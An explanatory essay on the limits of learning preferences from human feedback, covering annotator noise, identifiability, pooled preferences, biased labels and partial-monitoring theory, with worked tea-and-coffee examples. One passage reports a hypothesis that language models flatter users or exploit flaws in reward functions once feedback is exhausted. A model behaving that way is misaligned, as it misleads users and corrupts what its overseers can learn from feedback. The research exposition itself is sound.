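People often distinguish fewer levels than a rating scale offers. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified tones, tastes and other stimuli that varied in one respect. Their judgments carried about 2.6 bits on average, enough to tell six or seven categories apart without error. At that rate, a 100-point scale works more like a seven-point one, and identifying one of 1,000 preferences takes at least four ratings. But those stimuli had correct answers, and people may well be less consistent when they rate the quality of an essay.

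Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If two annotators each pick the better response with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 70% of comparisons, each is therefore right about 82% of the time, and each answer carries up to 0.31 bits. Treating the 70% agreement rate as each annotator's accuracy would lower that figure to 0.119 bits.

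This calculation assumes that the same response is better for both annotators. If they disagree because they want different things, each may be reporting their own preference accurately. More answers from the same mixed group would then show how common each preference is, but a single reward function fitted to all the answers might suit neither annotator.

Richer feedback can carry more information per answer. Picking the best of four responses gives at most 2 bits, and ranking all four gives at most about 4.6, because there are 24 possible orders. Adding a degree of confidence can help as much as adding options, provided that confidence is related to accuracy. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time when they feel sure and 50% when they don't, and each happens half the time, so they are right 70% of the time overall. If they mark which answers they are sure of, the average answer carries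 0.27 bits instead of 0.119, and the minimum number of answers needed to identify one of 1,000 preferences falls from 84 to 38.

Written feedback isn't limited to a fixed set of signals. A single note like "half as strong, in the blue cup" could identify one of 1,000 preferences, and so replace at least 84 of the noisy answers. But if the assistant responds to "half as strong" and "a bit weaker" in the same way, the two notes count as one signal.

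### Changing how people answer

An annotator's clear and consistent choices may still mislead the assistant if it interprets the question differently from the annotator. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's answers could be brought closer to what a learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple delivery game, where players lost 1 point per move, gained 1 per coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

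One vehicle might pick up a coin while driving away from the destination, while another takes the best route and collects nothing. A person who judges the quality of the decisions would prefer the second. An algorithm built on the usual assumption, that people prefer the stretch of driving that earns more points, would therefore underestimate the value of coins.

The researchers first compared three groups of about 40 people. One group saw the points each stretch of driving earned, another saw how far the driving fell short of the best possible, and a control group saw neither. Both displays brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended model, although the researchers hadn't told participants to use the numbers. Reward functions that an algorithm learned from these choices also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices, except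 that the points group only matched the control group when the algorithm had the most data.

This method isn't generally practical, because calculating the scores requires knowing the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn. The second experiment therefore taught people, ten in each group, to work out the scores themselves. Their choices again moved significantly towards the intended model. The learned reward functions also improved for the people who judged decisions, but did comparatively poorly for those who added up points, so a better fit to the model doesn't guarantee better learning.

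Training was also less effective when people had to apply it to a new game. Those trained to add up points continued to do so, but those trained to judge decisions matched that approach no better than untrained people did, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people already came close to judging decisions, which left less room for improvement.

Changing only the wording of the question takes less effort. It moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

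These methods still give people only two buttons, but they can make each answer easier to interpret, which helps a lot when answers are noisy. If training raised the share of answers that the algorithm interprets correctly from 70% to 80%, the minimum number of answers needed to identify one of 1,000 possible preferences would fall from 84 to 36. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the game's reward function at the start. They showed that people can learn to express a given goal in a certain way, but not that the same training would leave people's own preferences undistorted. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they thought they were training a system.

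### Is capacity per answer or in total?

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao derives a minimum risk that more labels alone can't reduce. This seems to contradict the calculation that ten perfect answers, or somewhat more than 84 noisy ones, can identify a lasting preference.

The proof starts with M possible targets, all equally likely. (M stands for the number of targets here, not signals.) Each target has its own good action, with a loss of at most ε. Any action that doesn't match the target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. C is the smaller of the capacities for judging and for expressing the judgment, averaged over contexts. The result is

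risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

with C in bits. In an identification game, ε is 0 and Δ is 1. With 1,000 targets and one answer that is right 70% of the time, the risk is at least 1 − 1.119/9.97, or about 89%.

This formula doesn't include the size of the dataset because Cao defines risk for a system that receives one piece of feedback about one target, along with some public context, and has to act on it. For datasets, the paper draws a new, independent target for every piece of feedback. The information in m answers about their m targets can then total up to m × C, and the paper uses this total in a separate upper bound on the risk. So C is a capacity per answer, and the total grows with the data, but no faster than the number of targets the system has to identify.

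If all m answers concern the same lasting target, the same proof gives a different result. The system can now use all of them, so m × C replaces C:

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (m × C + 1) / log₂ M)

With the same 1,000 targets and noisy answers, the minimum error probability falls from 89% after one answer to about 42% after 40. It reaches zero by the 76th answer, at which point the formula no longer limits the error. This happens before 84 answers because Fano's inequality is slightly loose. Cao doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from the steps in the paper.

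The claim that more labels can't help is therefore correct for a preference that changes every time, as in the online game. The system can still learn from past labels how to interpret feedback, just as an assistant can learn from past rounds what the buttons mean, but it can't learn from them what the next person wants. More labels do help the system learn a preference that stays the same across labels. If most annotators want accurate answers, for example, each label adds evidence of that, so developers can learn it more reliably by collecting more labels.

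The proof also assumes that the context provides no information about which of the M targets is correct. In practice, a prompt often rules out most of them before the person gives any feedback. For example, a request for a short summary in French excludes long answers and answers in English, so M should count only the remaining targets. If the prompt reduces the number of targets from 1,000 to 8, log₂ M falls from about 10 to 3, and the minimum risk after one noisy answer falls from 89% to 63%.

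Cao suggests that limited capacity might also help explain why language models flatter their users or exploit flaws in their reward functions. The idea is that once a system has extracted all the useful information from feedback, further training fits the feedback's quirks. The paper doesn't test this experimentally. A system with plenty of capacity can also fit quirks if annotators consistently reward something they don't want, such as a confident tone. Their errors then aren't independent, so more labels of the same kind only reinforce the wrong answer.

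## When no amount of feedback tells two preferences apart

An assistant that only asks "Hot or cold?" gets the same answer from someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee. Each answer is equally likely under both preferences, so no number of answers will change the assistant's odds of tea versus coffee.

If two preferences give every possible answer the same probability, whatever the assistant asks, no amount of data can tell them apart. "Asking" includes anything the assistant can try, such as bringing a drink and watching the reaction. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers were equally likely under both preferences too. If the probabilities differed even slightly for some question, the assistant could tell the preferences apart by collecting enough independent answers to it.

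Being unable to tell two preferences apart does harm only when they call for different responses. Suppose that for every response, the rewards lost under the two preferences add up to at least δ. The assistant behaves the same way under both, so it must lose at least δ/2 a round on average under one of them. For an assistant that brings either tea or coffee, δ is 1, while for one that only puts the kettle on, it is 0.

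### Rewards that predict the same choices

A person's choice between two results usually depends only on the difference between their rewards, as *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) assumes. Adding 5 to the reward for every drink therefore changes none of the person's answers. It doesn't change which drink is best either, so the assistant can ignore the addition.

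In a task with many steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behavior is best. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. Adding 2 points per step turns this loss into a gain of 1. If an annotator compares two four-step stretches of driving by their total points, both totals rise by 8, so the annotator's choice stays the same. But the robot should take the shortest route under the original reward and never arrive under the new one.

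*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model of human choice identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of stretches of behaviour reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the person's own. The paper proves that a model in which people compare total points can fail this test when a task can take different numbers of steps, when each stretch is a single step, or when the person never makes a mistake. Comparisons of single steps give no information about how much the person values later rewards relative to immediate ones.

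A person's mistakes can show how much more they value one option than another. Suppose water is worth 0, tea is worth 10, and coffee is worth either 1 or 9. The assistant can serve coffee, or use a faulty machine that makes tea half the time and water the other half, for an average of 5. It should use the machine if coffee is worth 1 and serve coffee if coffee is worth 9. A person who never errs ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water in both cases, so the assistant can't learn coffee's value from their choices between the drinks. A person who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts picks coffee over water 73% of the time if coffee is worth 1 and almost always if it is worth 9, so the assistant can distinguish the two cases by how often the person picks water.

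Knox and colleagues instead model people as judging decisions by how far they fall short of the best possible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later trained participants to judge this way. Suppose the robot loses a point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so the best total it can get is −5. After two steps towards the destination, it has lost 2 points and must lose at least 3 more, so its shortfall is 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 points and must lose at least 7 more, so its shortfall is 4. An annotator who adds up points gets −2 in both cases and is equally likely to pick either. One who compares shortfalls picks the steps towards the destination about 98% of the time, which shows that they want the robot to arrive.

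Comparisons of this kind provably identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. In a driving game, the model also predicted people's choices better than total points did. However, it assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

### Choices by a person who is still learning

A person who is still learning what they like may reveal little beyond their favourite option. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. The only assumption about the person is that their regret against the best single option is sublinear.

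The observer can then easily find the favourite by predicting that the person's last choice is the best one. In total, these predictions lose at most 1 more than the person's regret bound. But no method can learn the full set of rewards from every such person. For any method, the total error in its reward estimates grows linearly for at least one such person.

For example, suppose tea is worth 1, and the person tries tea, coffee and water 50 times each before settling on tea for good. If coffee is worth 0.8 and water 0.2, their regret is 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 50. If the values of coffee and water are swapped, the person makes the same choices and the regret is still 50. An observer who watches for years learns that tea is best. But if the tea runs out, the observer can't tell whether to bring coffee or water, and the wrong one is worth 0.6 less than the right one.

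Here, too, a less reliable person can be more informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), and whose estimates improve over time. With β = 5, once the estimates are accurate, this person picks tea 72% of the time, the drink worth 0.8 about 27% and the drink worth 0.2 about 1%. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can work out each reward from these frequencies, and the researchers prove that the observer's average error shrinks to zero. The continuing mistakes that make this possible lose the person about 0.064 of reward a round.

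### Annotators who want different things

Pooling answers from many people can hide how strongly they feel. Suppose developers have to choose between responses A and B for a population. In one case, 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 6. In the other, everyone prefers A by 0.118. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 52.9% of comparisons in both cases, even though B is better by 1.2 units on average in the first case and A is better in the second.

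*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general obstacle to learning from anonymous comparisons, which can't determine the average reward across types of people. The probability of choosing an option doesn't rise in a straight line with its advantage in reward. A strong preference moves the probability only a little further than a moderate one, so the average probability doesn't determine the average reward. If the line were straight, the share of wins would reveal the average difference in reward.

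Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Shirali and colleagues show that in this case, with enough data, DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developers included.

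For example, suppose 60% of people rank tea first, coffee second and water last, and 40% rank coffee first, water second and tea last. If people compare each pair equally often, tea wins 60% of its comparisons and coffee wins 70%, because everyone prefers coffee to water. If the developers leave out water, tea wins 60% and coffee 40%. Whether tea or coffee comes out ahead depends on whether water is included, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't change that.

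Knowing which answers came from the same person helps. In the example with A and B, an annotator who answers on two separate occasions picks A both times with probability 0.47 if there are two types, but only 0.28 if everyone is alike. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct part of DPO's error. They also find that, even with a label from every type on every comparison, a method that trains the model directly can learn the right policy only by using just the comparisons on which all types agree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding the other comparisons but takes more computation.

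### Feedback that misleads

Annotators who want the same thing can still be wrong in a consistent direction. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), Gaikwad considers two possible worlds that differ only on a fraction α of cases. On those cases, labels favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. On the rest, labels are coin tosses. Gaikwad derives a minimum loss after n questions of

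(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the reward at stake. When α and ε are both 0.1, the minimum falls below a ten-thousandth of γ after 1,000 questions. On this account, misleading labels slow learning but don't prevent it.

The definitions seem to imply that opposite preferences can produce the same feedback, at least when there are only two answers. Suppose the affected cases are medical questions, and annotators pick the confident answer over the cautious one 60% of the time. It could be that the confident answer is better and annotators are right 60% of the time, or that the cautious answer is better and they are right 40% of the time. The labels would be the same either way, so collecting more of them would not show which answer is better.

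Gaikwad also proposes an oracle that flags the affected cases, so that the learner can concentrate its questions there. That doesn't help in this example, because the learner would also need to know the direction of the bias. The assistant needs another kind of feedback, such as a doctor who checks some of the answers. The formulas do fit a milder problem, in which labels on the affected cases are right 60% of the time in both worlds. There, about 2,300 questions with the oracle would bring the expected loss below 1% of γ.

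Adding more annotators doesn't remove a bias they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies several sources of comparisons, each of which can deviate from an ideal judge. Over the whole run, each source's choice probabilities can deviate from the ideal by a total of at most ω. With T rounds and s sources, regret is at least on the order of √(T/s) or ω, whichever is larger.

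Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 25 reduces the first quantity from 100 to 20. If all the sources are off by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 500 regardless of the number of sources. Doubling the number of rounds doubles ω, so a constant bias can cause linear regret. If the total deviation stays fixed as the number of rounds grows, its effect per round shrinks to zero.

The learner's regret also depends on how it combines the sources. The algorithm by Shi and colleagues weights comparisons differently and has a regret of order √(T/s) + ω. They also construct a case in which a learner that pools all the labels as if they were unbiased has a regret of order ω√T. With ω = 50 and T = 10,000 rounds, ω√T is 5,000, whereas the bias adds only about 50 to the regret of their algorithm.

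### Seeing a symbol instead of the reward

Partial monitoring is the theory of learners that don't see their own reward. In each round, the learner chooses a response and sees a symbol, which depends on the response and on a hidden outcome. The learner knows two tables, which give the loss and the symbol for each combination of response and outcome. The sequence of outcomes is arbitrary but fixed in advance. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single response in hindsight.

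Suppose an assistant leaves either tea or coffee outside a person's closed door each day. The person has no buttons for giving feedback, so the assistant never hears from them. The hidden outcome is the drink the person wants.

| Response | Loss if tea is wanted | Loss if coffee is wanted | Symbol if tea is wanted | Symbol if coffee is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tea | 0 | 1 | silence | silence |
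| Leave coffee | 1 | 0 | silence | silence |

Regret in this game is linear in the number of rounds. Compare a person who always wants tea with one who always wants coffee. Neither gives the assistant any feedback, so it leaves coffee for each equally often on average, say c times in T rounds. Its regret is c with the first person and T − c with the second, and one of these is at least T/2. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the same two tables as its example of a hopeless game.

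Changing one feedback symbol makes the two preferences distinguishable. Suppose the person says "thanks" when they find coffee and wanted it, and otherwise stays silent. Silence after coffee then means they wanted tea. Leaving tea still reveals nothing, but the best possible regret falls to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes the same game with apples, in which an orchard can either sell an apple without knowing whether it is rotten, or taste it to find out and lose the sale.

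### The observability conditions

To find the best response, the learner doesn't need to know the loss of any response, only the difference between two of them. A pair of responses a and b is globally observable if there is a function v of responses and symbols such that, for every outcome i,

Σ_c v(c, symbol after c when the outcome is i) = (loss of a under i) − (loss of b under i)

The sum runs over all responses c. For tea and coffee, the right-hand side is −1 when the person wants tea and +1 when they want coffee. With "thanks" in the table, v can be −1 for silence after coffee, +1 for "thanks" after coffee, and 0 for silence after tea. Without "thanks", the left-hand side is the same number for both outcomes, so no function v satisfies the equation.

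The learner can also use the function to estimate the difference. If the assistant leaves coffee in a random 10% of rounds, it can count each "thanks" as +10, each silence after coffee as −10 and every other round as 0. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in loss.

Local observability is a stronger condition on neighbours. Two responses are neighbours if they tie for best at some mix of outcomes and any other response that ties with them has losses that are a fixed blend of theirs. The condition requires a function v that uses only the two neighbours and such blends. The learner can then find out which of two closely matched responses is better by using only responses that are nearly as good as the best. The game with "thanks" meets this condition because leaving coffee is one of the two responses being compared. When the two are close, leaving coffee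 adds almost no loss, and when they aren't, a few tries are enough to tell which is better.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use a spam filter to show why the loss incurred to get information matters. The filter can label an email "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but it gets no feedback on these labels. It can also answer "don't know", which has a loss of c and reveals the correct label. If both kinds of email are equally common, each guess loses 1/2 on average, so "don't know" is no worse than a guess if c is at most 1/2. If c is larger, every "don't know" adds to the regret.

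When each question adds regret, the filter has to limit how many it asks. Asking n questions adds regret proportional to n and leaves an error of about 1/√n in its estimate of how common each kind of email is. Acting on that estimate for T rounds can add about T/√n more regret. The two amounts balance when n is about T^(2/3), and the total regret is then also on the order of T^(2/3).

| Type of game | Condition | Regret | Spam filter | Order of regret after a million rounds |
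|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One response is best whatever happens | 0 | c = 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Every pair of neighbours is locally observable | √T | c = 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Hard | Every pair is globally observable, but some pair isn't locally observable | T^(2/3) | c = 0.6 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Some pair isn't globally observable | T | no "don't know" option | 500,000 |

Every game with finitely many responses and outcomes has one of these four rates, apart from logarithmic factors. Antos and colleagues proved this for almost all games with two outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by handling responses that are never the only best choice but may still be informative. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) later removed the logarithmic factor from the upper bound for easy games.

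*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) shows that, for arbitrary sequences, a related linear theory has the same thresholds. But games with a continuous range of responses still have no full classification, according to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023). Serving tea of any strength between 0 and 1 would be such a game.

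### Comparisons when preferences change

If the reward function stays the same, a learner can use comparisons to bring its average regret towards zero. Novoseller and colleagues proved this for long tasks, though the guarantee is asymptotic and Bayesian, so it holds after enough rounds and on average over a prior. Their learner tries two courses of action each round, sees which one the person prefers, and counts the regret of both.

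The classification of partial monitoring games also covers comparisons when preferences change every round. Suppose each drink is either acceptable, with a loss of 0, or unacceptable, with a loss of 1. The assistant can serve half a cup each of two drinks, and the person says which was better or that they were the same. The loss from serving half tea and half coffee is the average of the two drinks' losses, so it counts as a blend. The person's answer also shows the difference between the two losses. All neighbouring pairs are therefore locally observable, and regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, is possible for any sequence of preferences fixed in advance.

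The conclusion changes if some drinks are better by a little and others by a lot. Take two sequences in which tea is better in the same 60% of rounds and coffee in the other 40%, in an order drawn at random before play. In the first sequence, tea is better by 0.1 in its rounds and coffee is better by 0.9 in the rest. The second sequence swaps these margins. Always serving coffee is better than always serving tea by 0.30 a round in the first sequence, and worse by 0.50 a round in the second. The assistant hears the same answers in both, so it serves the same share of tea, p. Its regret per round is 0.30p in the first sequence and 0.50(1 − p) in the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these is 0.1875 or more.

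This is the pooled-annotator problem with rounds in place of people. An extra pair of symbols would fix it, because a person who can say "slightly better" or "much better" reveals the size of the difference. Noise would also fix it if the chance of picking tea rose in a straight line with tea's advantage, as Novoseller and colleagues assume in their proof. The share of wins would then give the average advantage even when the preferences kept changing, which it doesn't do under the Bradley–Terry curve.

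### What the observed reward contributes

In the online assistance game, the reward is also feedback for the assistant, and it can matter as much as the buttons.

Suppose a person wants tea or coffee equally often, in random order, and has two buttons. Whatever the assistant does, they stick to one code, either left for tea and right for coffee or the reverse. The presses look the same under both codes. If the assistant never sees a reward, its success rates under the two codes add up to at most 1, so it succeeds at most half the time under one of them. Since the best joint policy always succeeds, the assistant's regret under that code is at least T/2 over T rounds, even though there are as many signals as preferences. If the assistant sees the reward, it makes at most one mistake.

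For each button, an assistant that doesn't see rewards faces the table with silence in every cell. Seeing the reward is equivalent to putting the loss in the symbol table, which is how Antos and colleagues describe a bandit game. This makes regret of order √T possible. The T^(3/4) result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues depends on the assistant seeing the reward, because the person in their method ignores the assistant's mistakes and the assistant can only learn from the reward that it misread a button.

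If the person rated drinks only on request, and each request cost about as much as a wrong drink, the assistant would be playing a hard game instead of an easy one. Learning within a stretch of T/p rounds would then add about (T/p)^(2/3) to the regret, for a total of T^(2/3) × p^(1/3) over p stretches. With √T stretches this comes to T^(5/6), or about 100,000 after a million rounds, compared with about 32,000 for T^(3/4). (This rough calculation ignores constants, logarithms and the numbers of signals and responses.)

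A person who adapts can make up for the missing reward. If the assistant always brings tea for left and coffee for right, the person can see what arrives and learn which button to press. With fewer buttons than drinks, adapting is no longer enough, because the assistant doesn't know which drinks to assign to the buttons. The person would have to tell it, for instance by using the shared code for announcing a new policy.

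Real assistants are unlikely to observe the reward itself. They might see a rating, a thank-you or a returned cup, any of which can be uninformative or biased. If the person politely says "thanks" for coffee whether or not they wanted it, the feedback no longer depends on their preference, and the assistant in the two-drink game again has no way to learn which drink they prefer.

### Is the alignment dimension a similar condition?

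*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives an exact condition for learning which responses to a prompt are good. The learner knows a set of possible reward functions, each of which marks every response as good or bad. It trains on prompts, each with several responses from a reference model and labels showing which of them are good. It must then pick a good response to a new prompt from a list of candidates.

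A verdict on a pair of responses makes one good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs for which every combination of verdicts is possible. The researchers prove that the learner can succeed if and only if this number is finite. For example, suppose the prompts are the seven days of the week and the responses are tea and coffee, exactly one of which is good each day. The dimension is 7 if the good drink can vary freely from day to day, but only 1 if it is the same all week.

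Like the observability conditions, the alignment dimension ignores differences that don't affect the choice of response. In one of the paper's examples, each prompt has two responses, one that is always good and one that may be good or bad. There are infinitely many possible reward functions, but the dimension is 0 and the learner needs no training data. It picks the response that is always good if that is among the candidates. Otherwise it picks the other one, which must be good if any candidate is.

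However, the two conditions concern different obstacles. The game with silence in every cell has only two possible reward functions and a dimension of 1, yet no amount of feedback can tell them apart. The theorem by Hanneke and colleagues doesn't apply to this game, because they assume that labels show correctly which responses are good. The obstacle in their theorem is a set of possible rewards so varied that labels for old prompts give no information about new ones. If the good drink could vary freely over an endless calendar, the dimension would be infinite, even though one label for any given date would be enough to identify the good drink on that date.
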